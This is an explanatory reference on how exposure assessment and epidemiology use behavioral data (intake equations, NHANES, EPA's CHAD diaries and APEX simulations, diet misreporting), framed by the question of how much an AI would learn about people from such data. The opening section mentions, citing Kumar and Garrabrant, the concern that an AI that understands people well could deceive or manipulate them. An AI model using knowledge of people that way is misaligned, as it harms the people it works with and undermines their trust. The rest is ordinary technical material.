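# Human behavior in exposure assessment and epidemiological data, and what an AI can learn from it

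## Why exposure estimates need facts about behavior, and why that matters for AI

Exposure assessment is the branch of environmental health that estimates how much of a chemical or other agent reaches people, how often and for how long. Regulators use it to set limits for pesticide residues on food and to decide whether a polluted site needs cleaning up. Much of the work is chemistry and physiology, and the rest is about behavior. A solvent in a pond does not affect people who never swim, drink or fish there, so an assessor who understands the solvent still has to find out who does.

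Some AI safety researchers would like to see capable AI systems that do useful technical work while knowing as little as possible about people, because a system that understands people well could use that understanding to deceive or manipulate them. In toxicology or public health, such a system would know a lot about bodies, chemicals and environments and very little about what people do or want. But estimates of harm to people depend on what people do, so somebody would have to give the system facts about behavior. It is an open question how much it would learn about people in the process.

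Such proposals leave out what Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, call "human models". They use the term for models of human preferences that an AI system learns from what people say, choose or approve of, and for models of other aspects of human thinking and behavior. This category is broader than models of a mind, which represent beliefs, wishes and reasoning well enough to predict how a person will react to something new. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that knowledge of people is hard to keep out of an AI system. It is difficult, for example, to specify the task of designing a city's mass transit system without modeling the passengers, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them.

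### The intake equation

Assessors turn contact into a dose with one line of arithmetic. The version in EPA's *Exposure Assessment Tools by Routes*, an online guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covers anything a person swallows:

dose = (concentration × intake rate × frequency × duration) ÷ (body weight × averaging time)

Concentration is the amount of the chemical in the food, water or soil, for instance in milligrams per gram. Intake rate is how much of that food, water or soil the person swallows in a day. Frequency is the number of days a year this happens, and duration is the number of years it continues. The assessor multiplies these four together, divides by body weight in kilograms and by the averaging time in days, and gets milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The result is a potential dose, the amount that enters the mouth, and the gut may absorb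 only part of it.

Averaging time changes the estimated dose a good deal. For effects other than cancer, EPA sets it equal to the duration of the exposure. For cancer, assessors average the dose over a lifetime. In an example from the US health guide *Calculating Exposure Doses*, they average the dose from five years of contact over 70 years.

In an invented example, the fish in a lake carry 0.0002 milligrams of a contaminant per gram of flesh, and a man who weighs 70 kilograms eats a 200-gram portion once a week for ten years. Each portion holds 0.04 milligrams, so the 520 portions hold 20.8 milligrams. Dividing that total by his weight and by the 25,550 days in a 70-year life gives a lifetime average of about 0.0000116 milligrams, or 11.6 nanograms (billionths of a gram), per kilogram per day.

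Now keep the lake, the fish and the body weight as they are and change only the habits:

| Who eats the fish | Portion | Meals a year | Years | Lifetime average dose (ng/kg per day) | Average dose over the years of eating (ng/kg per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday visitor | 100 g | 6 | 2 | 0.13 | 4.7 |
| Weekly eater | 200 g | 52 | 10 | 11.6 | 81 |
| Angler who lives by the lake | 300 g | 156 | 40 | 209 | 366 |

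The angler's lifetime dose is 1,560 times the visitor's, though the chemistry is the same. By comparison, doubling body weight would only halve a dose. The ratio falls to 78 in the last column, because duration there appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. So an assessor studying a cancer-causing chemical has to know how long people keep up a habit, while for other long-term effects it is often enough to know how much and how often people are exposed.

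For small children who put their hands and toys in their mouths, EPA breaks the intake rate into smaller pieces of behavior: the area of skin or object that goes into the mouth each time, the number of times an hour, and the hours a day. If a floor leaves 0.0001 milligrams of pesticide on each square centimeter of a toddler's hand, and ten square centimeters go into the mouth ten times an hour for two hours, the child swallows 0.02 milligrams that day. Twenty times an hour would make it 0.04. (These numbers are invented too.)

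### Exposure factors

Most of the numbers in the equation are exposure factors. EPA (2025), in the first chapter of its *Exposure Factors Handbook*, defines them as factors "related to human behavior and characteristics" that help determine a person's exposure. Body weight is a characteristic, meals per year is a behavior, and daily water intake reflects both. The handbook has chapters on drinking water, food, soil and dust, mouthing, consumer products, and the time people spend on various activities. A National Academy of Sciences report on risk assessment and EPA's 1986 guidelines had both identified the need that led to the handbook.

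To choose an exposure factor, an assessor has to decide whose behavior to use. EPA gives many food and water rates in two forms: per capita, which averages over everyone in a survey, and consumer-only, which leaves out people who did not consume the item during the survey period. If one person in ten ate fish on the survey day, and ate 200 grams, the consumer-only rate is 200 grams a day and the per capita rate is 20. The per capita rate suits an estimate for a whole country, but it would underestimate tenfold the intake of a family that lives on its own catch. For the same reason, the handbook has separate fish intake rates for the general population, recreational anglers and Native American populations.

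Choosing which people to assess is part of defining what EPA calls a scenario, "a set of facts, assumptions, and inferences about how exposure takes place." One scenario is schoolchildren drinking from the taps at their elementary school, and another is construction workers swallowing soil on a polluted site. Somebody has to judge whether the scenario is true of the place being assessed. Where no data exist, assessors may use a deliberately cautious fixed assumption.

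### One number or a population of them

The lake example used one value for each factor and gave one dose for each person, which is a single-value estimate (EPA calls it "deterministic"). A probabilistic exposure model instead simulates many people. For each one, a computer draws a portion size, a number of meals and a number of years from the spread of values seen in surveys, then runs the intake equation. The result is a distribution of doses, from which the assessor can read the dose for a typical person or for the most exposed 1%.

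The two methods can give very different estimates for the most exposed people. Suppose portion size, meals a year and years by the lake vary independently, each with the same skewed (lognormal) spread. A cautious assessor might take the 95th percentile of each factor, which one person in 20 exceeds, and multiply the three. Only about one person in 450 gets a dose above the result, so the estimate describes someone far more unusual than the assessor intended.

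But independence is itself an assumption about behavior, and a doubtful one for a fishing lake. People who love fishing probably eat the fish more often, in bigger helpings, and stay in the area longer. In the extreme case, where the three habits rise and fall exactly together, one person in 20 gets a dose above that same figure. The two populations have identical statistics for each habit and differ only in which habits occur in the same person. A probabilistic model that draws each factor separately will miss this difference no matter how many people it simulates.

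### Exposure assessment and epidemiology

An exposure assessor can work on a chemical that has not yet made anyone ill. The assessor predicts a dose, and a toxicologist judges, often from animal experiments, what a dose of that size might do. Epidemiology, the study of how disease is distributed among people and why, examines the same hazards but starts from people and their illnesses. To find out whether the lake fish cause liver disease, an epidemiologist would compare people who eat a lot of them with people who eat few or none and count the cases in each group.

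Behavior affects that comparison in two ways. The epidemiologist has to find out each person's exposure, often years after the event, and also has to account for confounders, which are factors linked to both the exposure and the disease. If keen anglers also drink more beer, they may have more liver disease because of the drinking, and a study without data on drinking can wrongly attribute it to the fish. Epidemiological records therefore tend to hold many facts about people's lives that intake equations leave out.

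### NHANES, the survey behind many of the numbers

Both fields use data from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It began as a series of separate surveys in the early 1960s and became continuous in 1999. According to CDC's *About NHANES*, it is the only national health survey to combine dietary interviews, health exams and laboratory tests for participants of all ages, and about 5,000 people take part each year.

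For 2025–2026, the statisticians pick 20 areas of the country for each year, then clusters of blocks within them, then addresses, then people at those addresses. CDC's *Sample Design Tables 2025-2026* show 10,753 addresses and 10,448 selected people. CDC expected 5,882 of those people to complete an interview and 5,000 to complete an examination.

CDC's *Supporting Statement A* (2025), the agency's request for approval of the current round, describes what participants do. An interviewer visits the home and asks about health and the household. Adults answer the questions on alcohol, depression and reproductive health by themselves on a computer. In two telephone interviews on different days, participants report what they ate and drank over 24 hours. Staff examine participants in a mobile clinic and take blood from those aged one and over and urine from those aged three and over. Laboratories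 test the samples for lead, mercury, pesticide residues, chemicals from plastics and cosmetics, and cotinine, which shows contact with tobacco. CDC publishes national figures for these chemicals in a cumulative report, and its *What's New* (2026) lists new tables for 76 of them.

The survey's weak point is who takes part. In 1988–1994, 86% of the people selected were interviewed and 78% were examined, according to CDC's *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES)*. In the last completed round, from August 2021 to August 2023, the rates were 34.5% and 25.6%. CDC's *NHANES August 2021 August 2023 Response Rates* lists 11,933 people interviewed, 8,860 examined, and 6,754 with a usable first dietary interview. That last group was just under a fifth of the people selected. Among men in their twenties, 12.7% of those selected had a usable first dietary interview, which amounts to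 196 men for the whole country.

Statisticians correct for refusals by giving more weight to participants from groups in which many people refused. The correction works if, within each group, those who refused resemble those who agreed. That may be roughly true for blood pressure, but it is harder to believe for habits, since someone who works nights or distrusts officials may also eat and work differently from a neighbor who agrees to take part.

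NHANES is running in 2026 after several disruptions. CDC paused it after August 2023 to redesign the sample and build new mobile clinics. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the Trump administration laid off the staff who plan the survey, then began recalling them within days (Axios, *HHS recalls laid-off health statistics staff*, 2025). On November 17, the department told all 954 employees with layoff notices to return (KFF Health News, *All HHS Workers Laid Off During Shutdown Have Been Brought Back*). In the summer of 2026, the survey spent two months in Washington County, Pennsylvania, where it invited more than 650 households (Observer-Reporter, *National health survey stops at Tanger Outlets*, 2026). In October it reached Socorro, Texas, one of 20 locations, and was due to stay until mid-December (Tricarico, *Socorro selected for national health survey offering free medical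 exams*, 2026).

CDC expects to release the first data from this round by September 2027 and warns that they may not be comparable with earlier years. Until then, the newest NHANES figures on Americans' diets and blood chemistry date from 2023. CDC has removed identifying details from the public files, and anyone can download them, so a developer could give an AI this material in an afternoon.

### Four kinds of behavioral knowledge

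This reference sorts the behavioral knowledge in its sources into four kinds, so that it can compare sources as different as a food survey and a factory's job titles. This is a working scheme made for this reference and is not an established classification in exposure science or AI safety.

- Rates are how often or how much. Example: adults in the county eat lake fish once a week on average.
- Patterns are who, when and with what. Example: retired men with boats eat the most, mainly in summer, and they take the largest portions.
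- Sequences are one person's days or history. Example: a woman ate the fish throughout her childhood, moved away at 18 and came back at 40.
- Reasons are beliefs, wishes and fears. Example: a man goes on eating the fish after a health warning because he thinks the county exaggerates.

The intake equation uses rates of behavior, but a probabilistic model also needs the right patterns of behavior to estimate exposure correctly for the most exposed people. The equation ignores the sequence of exposures and keeps only their total. Swallowing 20.8 milligrams in one childhood summer therefore gives the same lifetime average as swallowing that amount over ten adult years, if body weight is the same, even though some health effects depend on the peak dose.

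The equation has no term for people's reasons, but those reasons start to matter when circumstances change. If the county puts up a warning sign at the lake, last year's rates are no longer enough to estimate next year's doses, and the assessor has to predict how people will react. One way is to understand why they eat the fish. Another is to look up how fish consumption changed at other lakes after similar warnings. An AI could do that using only rates and patterns, without understanding what a warning means to the person who reads it.

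NHANES has features of both sides of this division. It surveys each participant once, so it has plenty of data on rates and patterns but little on sequences beyond two days of meals. But the same files that record fish and tap water consumption also contain people's answers about alcohol, drug use and depression.

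## Time-activity diaries and the simulation of daily life

NHANES measures what people eat and what is in their blood. To estimate what someone breathes, an assessor also needs to know where that person was hour by hour, because an air pollutant can be several times more concentrated in one place than in another. Suppose that ozone, the main gas in summer smog, stands at 70 parts per billion outdoors and 15 indoors. A child who spends one hour of the day outside has an average exposure of about 17 parts per billion over the 24 hours, and a child who spends five hours outside averages about 26. (These concentrations are invented.)

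Much of what assessors know about those hours comes from time-activity diaries, which record where a person was and what they were doing through one day. Some people fill in the diary as the day goes on, and others reconstruct the day afterwards for a telephone interviewer.

### What one record holds

EPA has gathered American diaries of this kind into the Consolidated Human Activity Database (CHAD). In *The Consolidated Human Activity Database (CHAD) Documentation and User's Guide*, Graham, Isaacs and colleagues (2019) count 179,250 diary-days from 23 studies, each covering 24 hours of one person's life. Of these, 124,517 (69%) come from the American Time Use Survey, a telephone survey that the Census Bureau runs every year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Interviewers ask one person aged 15 or over in each household, once, about the previous day. The survey excludes active military personnel,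 prisoners and residents of nursing homes.

Most of the other studies are much smaller, and several followed people who might be vulnerable to air pollution. In one, 38 people in North Carolina kept diaries for a week in each season while researchers measured the fine particles around them. Thirty had high blood pressure and eight had implanted heart defibrillators.

CHAD consists of two files. One describes the person and the day: age, sex, race, education, household income, occupation group, type of housing, the weather, and whether the person smokes, has asthma or is pregnant. The other lists what happened, one event per line. Part of a working day might look like this (the person is invented, the categories are CHAD's):

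| Start | Minutes | Activity | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | 20 | Shower | Bathroom |
| 07:20 | 25 | Eat | Kitchen |
| 07:45 | 15 | Travel to/from work | Travel by car |
| 08:00 | 10 | Travel to/from work | Travel by car |
| 08:10 | 50 | Work, income-related only | Office building |

The drive takes up two lines because EPA splits every event at the hour so that its models can line the diaries up with air quality data. The long list of activities has separate codes for lawn weeding, bingo, practicing religion, working for a political party, and "think and relax".

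No study in the database has data for every field. The American Time Use Survey data include income, occupation and pregnancy but not smoking. The National Human Activity Pattern Survey (NHAPS), whose coding system EPA extended for CHAD, includes smoking but not income. Someone studying how smoking and income together relate to a person's day could use only a small part of the database.

According to *The National Human Activity Pattern Survey (NHAPS)* (2001), EPA sponsored the survey mainly to supply data for probabilistic exposure models. Interviewers reached 9,386 people in the 48 contiguous states between 1992 and 1994, and completed an interview in 63% of the households they contacted. Respondents spent 87% of their time in buildings and about 6% in vehicles, or nearly 21 hours and just under an hour and a half a day. That leaves roughly an hour and 40 minutes outdoors. Most exposure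 to outdoor pollution may therefore happen indoors, after the pollution has leaked in, and an assessor who used only outdoor monitor readings would be describing a small part of the day.

The database seems to have stopped growing, but anyone can still download it from EPA's *Consolidated Human Activity Database (CHAD)*, a web page that EPA last updated on December 1, 2025. The newest version there dates from 2019–2020, and no study in the collection runs past 2013. The American Time Use Survey portion ends in 2011, although later years were already available when EPA wrote its guide.

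### How coders fill the gaps

Diaries are often incomplete. If an entry does not fit one category, such as eating while watching television, the coder can enter U for "uncertain". If there is no entry, because the person refused or the diary stopped early, X is entered for both activity and place so that the day still adds up to 24 hours. EPA also flags days that look wrong and lets users decide what to do with them. One flag marks employed people whose weekday travel time in the morning rush hours differs from their evening travel time by more than a factor of two, if either is at least 30 minutes.

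Coders had to guess the location for many other entries. The American Time Use Survey does not record where people slept or washed, or whether they were indoors or outdoors at home, which matters for estimating exposure to smog. The coders assumed that people do interior housework inside and lawn care outside, but this still left 32% of activities at a residence labeled neither indoors nor outdoors. They assigned about 275,000 sleep events to the home the person had just been in.

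In the North Carolina study, participants wrote in their own words and coders interpreted the entries. If someone wrote only "wife cooking", the coder entered "general household activities" for the husband. Some participants repeated their last activity before bed, such as "eat dinner", on every remaining line of the diary, and the coder changed all but the first of these entries to sleep. The coder recorded "parking lot" with no further detail as walking.

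These guesses are sensible and probably distort estimates of particle exposure very little. But because of them, CHAD contains some of the coders' common sense about ordinary life as well as what the participants reported. An AI trained on the files would learn both and could not always tell them apart.

### Pools and matching in APEX

The EPA's Air Pollutants Exposure model (APEX) uses these diaries to estimate exposure. It simulates a large number of people in a city or region and assigns each one an age, sex, employment status, home district and physical characteristics. It also requires a record of each person's activities for every hour of the simulated period, which may be a whole year. Hardly anyone has kept a diary for that long, so APEX assembles a diary for each simulated person from single days in CHAD. *Air Pollutants Exposure Model Documentation (APEX, Version 5.2)* (Glen, 2023)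 describes three ways to do this.

All of them begin by sorting diaries into pools. A diary pool contains days that suit one kind of simulated day, such as weekend days with a maximum temperature between 70 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit. The user sets the boundaries.

Temperature and day type are reasonable ways to sort diaries. In *Longitudinal variability of time-location/activity patterns of population at different ages*, Wu, Bennett and colleagues (2011) collected repeated diaries from 206 California households over up to 18 months. They found that the difference between weekdays and weekends was a primary source of variation in how people spent their time, followed by season. In a dissertation using the American Time Use Survey, Vahedi found that people spend 50 more minutes outdoors on weekends than on weekdays. Accounting for this difference changed the estimated effect of ozone on respiratory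 illness in California, especially for adults aged 20 to 64.

Narrow pools would match the simulated day more closely, but they contain too few diaries. Glen gives the example of a pool with only two diaries, one from a person who played golf most of the day. Everyone APEX simulated from that pool would seem to spend many hours outdoors on average, and simulating more people would not correct this.

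APEX then compares the simulated person with the people who kept the diaries. It never selects a diary from someone of the other sex or with a different employment status. Age doesn't have to match exactly. With a 10% setting, a simulated 30-year-old can receive diary days from people aged 27 to 33 and, with a lower probability, from people aged 24 to 26 or 34 to 36. Users can also match by occupation. The diary file that APEX reads has no columns for income, smoking or pregnancy, so APEX can't match on these characteristics even where CHAD records them.

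### The D and A method

The simplest way to build the year is to pick a matching diary at random for each day. Glen considers this adequate for estimating average exposures. It works badly for individuals, because long days outside and days indoors cancel out over 365 random draws, and every simulated ten-year-old boy ends the year with nearly the same total time outdoors. In reality, some boys are outside a lot all year, and they breathe the most ozone.

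The second method uses two statistics to bring these lasting differences back. D is the share of the variation in a habit that comes from differences between people:

D = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance within one person's days)

The variance between people is the variance of their long-run averages. If D is 0, everybody has the same average and the only variation is from day to day. If D is 1, each person does the same amount every day. The other statistic, A, is the correlation between one day and the next for the same person. A value of 0 means yesterday's amount doesn't help predict today's, and a negative value means people tend to alternate between high and low days.

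Glen takes estimates of D and A from a study of 163 children in Southern California, who each provided about 60 days of data in six-day stretches once a month. For time outdoors, D was 0.19, so roughly four-fifths of the variation was between different days for the same child, and A was 0.22. Boys had a slightly higher D than girls (0.21 against 0.15). For travel time, D was about the same, at 0.18, but A was only 0.07, so a child's travel time on one day was only weakly related to travel time the next day.

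With the outdoor-time values, APEX builds one child's year as follows.

1. It sorts the diaries in each pool by minutes spent outdoors and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for its place in the order. If a pool has 200 equally suitable diaries, the one that ranks 150th from the bottom scores (150 − 0.5) ÷ 200, or about 0.75.
2. It draws a personal target for the child, with equal probability anywhere between (1 − √D)/2 and (1 + √D)/2. The square root of 0.19 is 0.436, so the target falls between 0.28 and 0.72. Suppose this child gets 0.72, which makes them one of the most outdoor children in the simulation.
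3. It draws a score for every day of the year, plus about 15 spare ones, from a beta distribution (a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1) whose mean is the target T. The two shape parameters are 2T/(1 − D) and 2(1 − T)/(1 − D). With D this low the curve is wide, and even this child scores below 0.5 on about one day in five.
4. It draws the child's own value of A, which varies around 0.22 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and puts the scores in a new order to match it. For a child whose own A is exactly 0.22, a day that scored 0.9 makes the program look for a score around 0.59 for the next day, and a day that scored 0.1 makes it look for one around 0.41. The spare scores prevent bad fits toward the end of the year.
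5. For each date it goes to the right pool and takes the diary whose score is closest.

Step 2 uses the square root of D so that the variance of the range is D times the variance of the whole pool's scores. The variance of a uniform distribution is its width squared, divided by 12. A range of width √D therefore has a variance of D/12, while the pool's scores, which run evenly from 0 to 1, have a variance of 1/12.

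Because APEX uses scores instead of minutes, it can carry a child's tendency to spend time outdoors from one diary pool to another. The pool for warm Sundays may have a diary with six hours outdoors when the pool for cold Mondays has none, but every pool has a diary with a score near 0.75.

If APEX picked days at random, the children's average scores for the year would have a standard deviation of about 0.015. With D at 0.19, the standard deviation is about 0.126, roughly eight times as large, so the simulation includes children with persistently high exposure.

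Still, the numbers come from one study of children in one part of California, and only about 40 of them kept diaries at the same time. A user who simulates retired people in Ohio has to assume values for D and A or find other data.

### Reusing a small set of days

The third method, which Glen calls cluster-Markov, sorts diaries into types of day. The user divides CHAD's places into at most five groups, for example home, outdoors and vehicles. For each diary, APEX divides the time spent in each group by the average over all diaries, and assigns the diary to the group with the highest ratio. A day with three hours outside can therefore count as an outdoor day even if the person was at home for most of it.

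Then APEX looks at the people in CHAD who kept more than one diary and counts how often one type of day followed another. In an invented case with two types, there are 100 pairs of days:

| | Next day at home | Next day outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Day at home | 40 | 20 |
| Day outdoors | 20 | 20 |

Each cell's weight is its count times the grand total, divided by the product of its row and column totals. For an outdoor day after an outdoor day, that is (20 × 100) ÷ (40 × 40), or 1.25. If outdoor days make up 40% of the current pool, the chance of another one is 0.4 × 1.25, or 50%. After a day at home, the weight for an outdoor day is 0.83 and the chance is 33%. This is a first-order Markov chain because no day before the previous one affects the weight.

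CHAD has over 20,000 such pairs, but they are spread over 108 combinations of six starting pools, six ending pools and three age groups, and some combinations are very rare. APEX replaces any count of zero with 0.5 so that no transition is impossible.

For each simulated person, APEX picks one diary for every combination of pool and type, and uses those diaries all year. With six pools and three types, a person has 18 diaries, each used about 20 times. The simulated people therefore have steady habits, probably too steady. If a person's diary for a mild Saturday includes a museum visit, that person will visit a museum at the same minute on every mild Saturday for which the program draws the same type.

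### From a year of diaries to a dose

After APEX has simulated where a person is throughout the year, it calculates their exposure from the pollutant concentration at each place and time. Estimating a dose also requires the person's breathing rate, so APEX assigns each activity a rate of energy use, expressed as a multiple of the resting rate. It also tracks the person's oxygen debt, because people cannot sustain full effort indefinitely and continue to breathe heavily after they stop. Recovery from the largest possible debt takes between 8 and 16 hours, depending on the person. Each simulated person's physical characteristics stay consistent, even though their diary days come from many different people.

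Other EPA programs use the same diaries. The Stochastic Human Exposure and Dose Simulation (SHEDS) models include versions for particles, toxic air pollutants, and chemicals that reach people by several routes at once. CHAD supplies the daily routine for these models, and assessors have to add data on diet and products from other sources.

### What gets lost when the days come from strangers

The D and A method makes a simulated person consistent in one habit, the one the user has chosen. Everything else in the diaries comes along by accident. A woman whose outdoor time is realistically steady may go to church on Sunday, play bingo on Monday and never do either again, and unless the user matches by occupation she may be a nurse one day and a roofer the next. (Matching by job would still leave out the differences between workers in the same job.)

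Real people are quite consistent in some of these other habits. Wu and colleagues calculated the between-person share of variance, the same idea as D, for many places and activities. Most values were between 0.10 and 0.43, but the value was 0.74 for time spent at the office and about 0.7 for the number of times a week that adults went to a food store. A method that ignores this consistency will underestimate the exposure of people who repeatedly encounter a chemical in one place.

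Whether a simulation needs realistic long-term activity patterns depends on the question. *Ranking Cancer Risks of Organic Hazardous Air Pollutants in the United States* used diaries for adults aged 18 to 65 and extended them to a lifetime without such patterns, so a person in the model went shopping or out to eat either every day or never. The paper acknowledges that this misstates how much an individual's time use varies, but argues that it still captures the variability across the population. That seems fair enough for ranking chemicals, but it would be a poor basis for identifying the people most at risk.

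The diaries also do not record why people do things. CHAD shows that a man mowed the lawn at two in the afternoon, but it has no field for whether he enjoys mowing, promised his wife he would do it, or wanted to finish before the rain. APEX does not need this information, because another person's afternoon can substitute for his if the location and exertion are right. It estimates the distribution of exposures from patterns and short sequences of activity alone.

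*Simulating exposure-related behaviors using agent-based models embedded with needs-based artificial intelligence* describes a different approach, a program called ABMHAP in which simulated people act on their needs. In models of this type, a need for something such as rest or food grows until the agent acts on it. The paper covers four behaviors of working adults who live alone, and reports that the approach may be suitable for simulating them. Its next step was to calibrate the program on diaries from CHAD that follow the same person over several days. These needs can make an agent eat, but they don't represent beliefs, so the agent could not decide to stay indoors because of something it had heard.

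### One remembered day, long ago, in America

The American Time Use Survey and NHAPS together supply about three-quarters of CHAD, and each covers one day per person. An assessor cannot tell from a single day whether someone swims every week or swam once that year. D and A cannot be estimated from such data, so they come from small studies that followed people for longer. Wu and colleagues attribute the scarcity of long diaries partly to their cost.

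Both surveys also depend on memory. An interviewer can insist that a respondent fill in a gap, but the respondent may not remember exactly when something began or how long it took. In the American Time Use Survey, people who were doing two things at once have to name the main one, and if they cannot, the interviewer records whichever they mentioned first. The survey does not record the other activity unless it is childcare, so it underestimates the time people spend on background activities such as listening to music. Diaries that people fill in as they go can contain errors too. In a Seattle study, the times recorded in 171 of the 15-minute blocks did not add up to 15 minutes.

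It is harder to judge how much the age of the data matters. NHAPS took place before smartphones and before large numbers of people worked from home. Its broad shares may still hold, because the time people spent in buildings and vehicles was fairly constant between a California study of the late 1980s and NHAPS in the 1990s. Over the same period, though, the number of Californians exposed to tobacco smoke seems to have fallen. Habits can also shift within a year or two. Between 2007 and 2009, Wu and colleagues saw parents become more likely to travel on a given day, while time spent on work and shopping declined. They suggest a link to the sharp drop in gasoline prices in the fall of 2008 and to the recession.

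Assessors working outside the United States need other sources, and *Exploring Global Exposure Factors Resources for Use in Consumer Exposure Assessments* collects some of them, including databases on activity patterns. Canada has run its own survey twice. *Effects of Age, Season, Gender and Urban-Rural Status on Time-Activity* covers the second round and notes that the first round and NHAPS both found that people spent most of the day indoors. But Canada and the United States are rich, neighboring countries with cold winters, so their agreement does not show that the finding would hold in a farming district in India, where people may work outside all day and cook over an open fire.

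### Phones, GPS and generated diaries

A phone with GPS can log its position every few seconds for months. Assessors would then have long sequences for the same person, with times that do not depend on memory, and could estimate D and A for far more people than the California study covered. But GPS does not record what a person is doing. It is often several meters off and works poorly inside buildings, so it cannot reliably distinguish a kitchen from the yard behind it. It also tracks the phone, which its owner may leave behind. The North Carolina coders had a similar problem with monitoring vests. When a participant left the vest at home, they coded the location as indoors at home even if the person had gone out.

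Partly for these reasons, researchers still ask people to keep written diaries. Under the 2025 protocol for the *West London Healthy Home and Environment (WellHome) Study*, children aged 5 to 17 with asthma or allergic symptoms keep activity diaries for two 28-day periods. The diary has only four categories of place: home, outdoors, in transportation and other indoors.

Language models offer another way to get long diaries. A developer can describe a 34-year-old nurse in Ohio to a model and ask for her whole February, and the days will be consistent with one another in a way that APEX's are not, with the same job, children and church throughout. But the diary, however believable, does not record what a real person did. The model has learned from text, in which people tend to describe notable days, and from published summaries of the surveys that such diaries would be meant to replace. Before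 an assessor could rely on these diaries, somebody would have to compare them with real ones on more than average hours. Generated people could match the 87% indoors perfectly and still be far too alike or far too regular, which D and A would reveal.

A model that can write an account of the nurse's February has also learned a great deal about daily life without CHAD, so withholding the diaries from it would achieve little. How much a model could learn from the diaries matters mainly if it starts with very little text about people.

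### When the diaries record a reaction

Economists call the steps people take to reduce their own exposure to a hazard "averting behavior." One study in CHAD, the Ozone Averting Behavior Study, looked for it in children aged 2 to 12. It collected diaries on high-ozone and low-ozone days in the 35 US metropolitan areas with the worst ozone, during the summer of 2002 and in August 2003. About half of the children had asthma. Each child contributed at most six days, none of them consecutive, for a total of 2,907 diary-days.

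In *The missing piece*, Mansfield, Johnson and Van Houtven (2006) combined an activity-diary study's estimate of how much less time children spent outdoors on high-ozone days with a survey of how much parents would pay to avoid restrictions on their child's outdoor time. They argue that being kept indoors is a loss even if the child doesn't get sick, so counting only illness would undervalue clean air.

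The version in CHAD shows the reaction only indirectly. It has the child's zip code, the date, the weather and whether the child has asthma, but no field for the ozone level that day or for whether a parent had heard a warning. To find the effect, researchers have to join the diaries to pollution records, and even then the raw numbers can mislead. In *National Evidence on Air Pollution Avoidance Behavior*, Bäck, Kuminoff and colleagues matched the time-use diaries of about 33,000 Americans from 2003 to 2010 with pollution levels and public health warnings. In the raw data, people spent more time outdoors as pollution rose, partly because pollution and weather are correlated. After allowing for the weather, they found that children and older adults cut back on outdoor leisure when pollution reached very unhealthy levels.

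This creates a problem for APEX, which pools diaries by temperature and day of the week but does not match them to people by asthma status. It may assign a healthy child on a clean, hot day the afternoon of a child with asthma whose parents kept them indoors because of smog. APEX also keeps the diaries fixed when air quality changes. If a regulation halved ozone in Los Angeles, some parents might let their children stay outside longer, and the children's exposure would fall by less than APEX predicts.

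To correct for that, a modeler would need to know how outdoor time changes with ozone and with warnings, for different ages and for children with and without asthma. As with the anglers and the warning sign, an AI could learn these patterns from past records. But those records would be of little help if officials issued a new kind of warning, or if parents stopped trusting the old one.

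## Diet surveys and why people misreport what they eat

To estimate exposure to a contaminant in food, an assessor needs to know what a person ate and how much. Most of this evidence comes from memory, as it does for where people spent their time. Unlike a reported hour in the yard, though, a food report can be checked against a laboratory measurement of how much energy the person's body uses. Over a week or two, the energy in the food should roughly match the energy used, unless the person is gaining or losing weight. In national surveys the two often disagree, nearly always because people report eating too little.

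### Recalls, diaries and questionnaires

In a 24-hour recall, a trained interviewer asks someone what they ate and drank the day before. Murakami and Livingstone (2015), in *Prevalence and characteristics of misreporting of energy intake in US adults*, describe the five steps that NHANES interviewers have followed since 2002:

1. The respondent lists everything they remember.
2. The interviewer reads out foods and drinks that people often forget.
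3. The respondent gives the time of each meal or snack and a name for it.
4. The interviewer asks for details and portion sizes, and goes over the gaps between meals.
5. The respondent gets one last chance to remember something.

Step 2 already draws on some knowledge of people, since somebody had to find out what they forget.

A food diary avoids part of the memory problem because people write things down as they eat. Britain's National Diet and Nutrition Survey (NDNS) used four-day diaries, in which people described portions in household terms, such as two dessert spoons of baked beans. Parents filled them in for younger children. But people who know they have to write down a biscuit may decide not to eat it.

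People filling out a food frequency questionnaire, the most common of these tools, report how often they ate each item on a long list over the past few months or year. They rely on a general impression of their diet, whereas people answering a recall try to remember particular meals. Psychologists suspect that general impressions shift more easily than memories of particular meals toward what people ought to eat.

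The questionnaire covers a longer period than two days of recall. A woman who eats swordfish once a month has only about a 6% chance of eating it on either of those days.

### From the plate to the dose

Coders have to turn these reports into grams before anyone can calculate a dose. *Measurement error in total energy intake in the United Kingdom National Diet and Nutrition Survey* (Venables, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes how British coders do this. They use the packaging participants saved, manufacturers' websites, information from school caterers and a government book of standard portions. Where a diary gives no usable amount, they enter a default. A database then supplies the energy and nutrients in each food.

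For a contaminant, the assessor replaces the nutrient data with laboratory measurements of the chemical in each food. The assessor then applies the intake equation from the first section to every food and adds up the results. Mixed dishes need a recipe, because a laboratory may have tested wheat and tomatoes but not pizza.

Suppose that a woman who weighs 60 kilograms eats the following in one day, along with other food that is free of the contaminant. (All the numbers are invented.)

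| Food | Amount | Contaminant per gram | Contaminant eaten | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna | 100 g | 0.30 µg | 30 µg | 120 kcal |
| Rice | 200 g | 0.05 µg | 10 µg | 260 kcal |
| Cake | 80 g | none | 0 | 300 kcal |
| Soda | 330 g | none | 0 | 140 kcal |

Her dose is 40 micrograms, or 0.67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. If she leaves out the cake and the soda, her report is 440 kilocalories short but the estimated dose stays the same. If she leaves out the tuna, it is only 120 kilocalories short but the estimate falls by three-quarters. So an assessor can know that a report understates her energy intake without knowing whether the estimated dose is wrong.

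### How doubly labelled water works

The standard way to measure energy use outside a laboratory is with doubly labelled water, which contains heavy but harmless forms of hydrogen and oxygen. In the British survey, participants drank a dose matched to their weight and gave a urine sample on each of the next ten days. The heavy hydrogen leaves the body only in water, while the heavy oxygen leaves in both water and exhaled carbon dioxide, so it disappears faster. From the difference between the two rates, researchers calculate how much carbon dioxide the body produced, which is roughly proportional to the energy it used.

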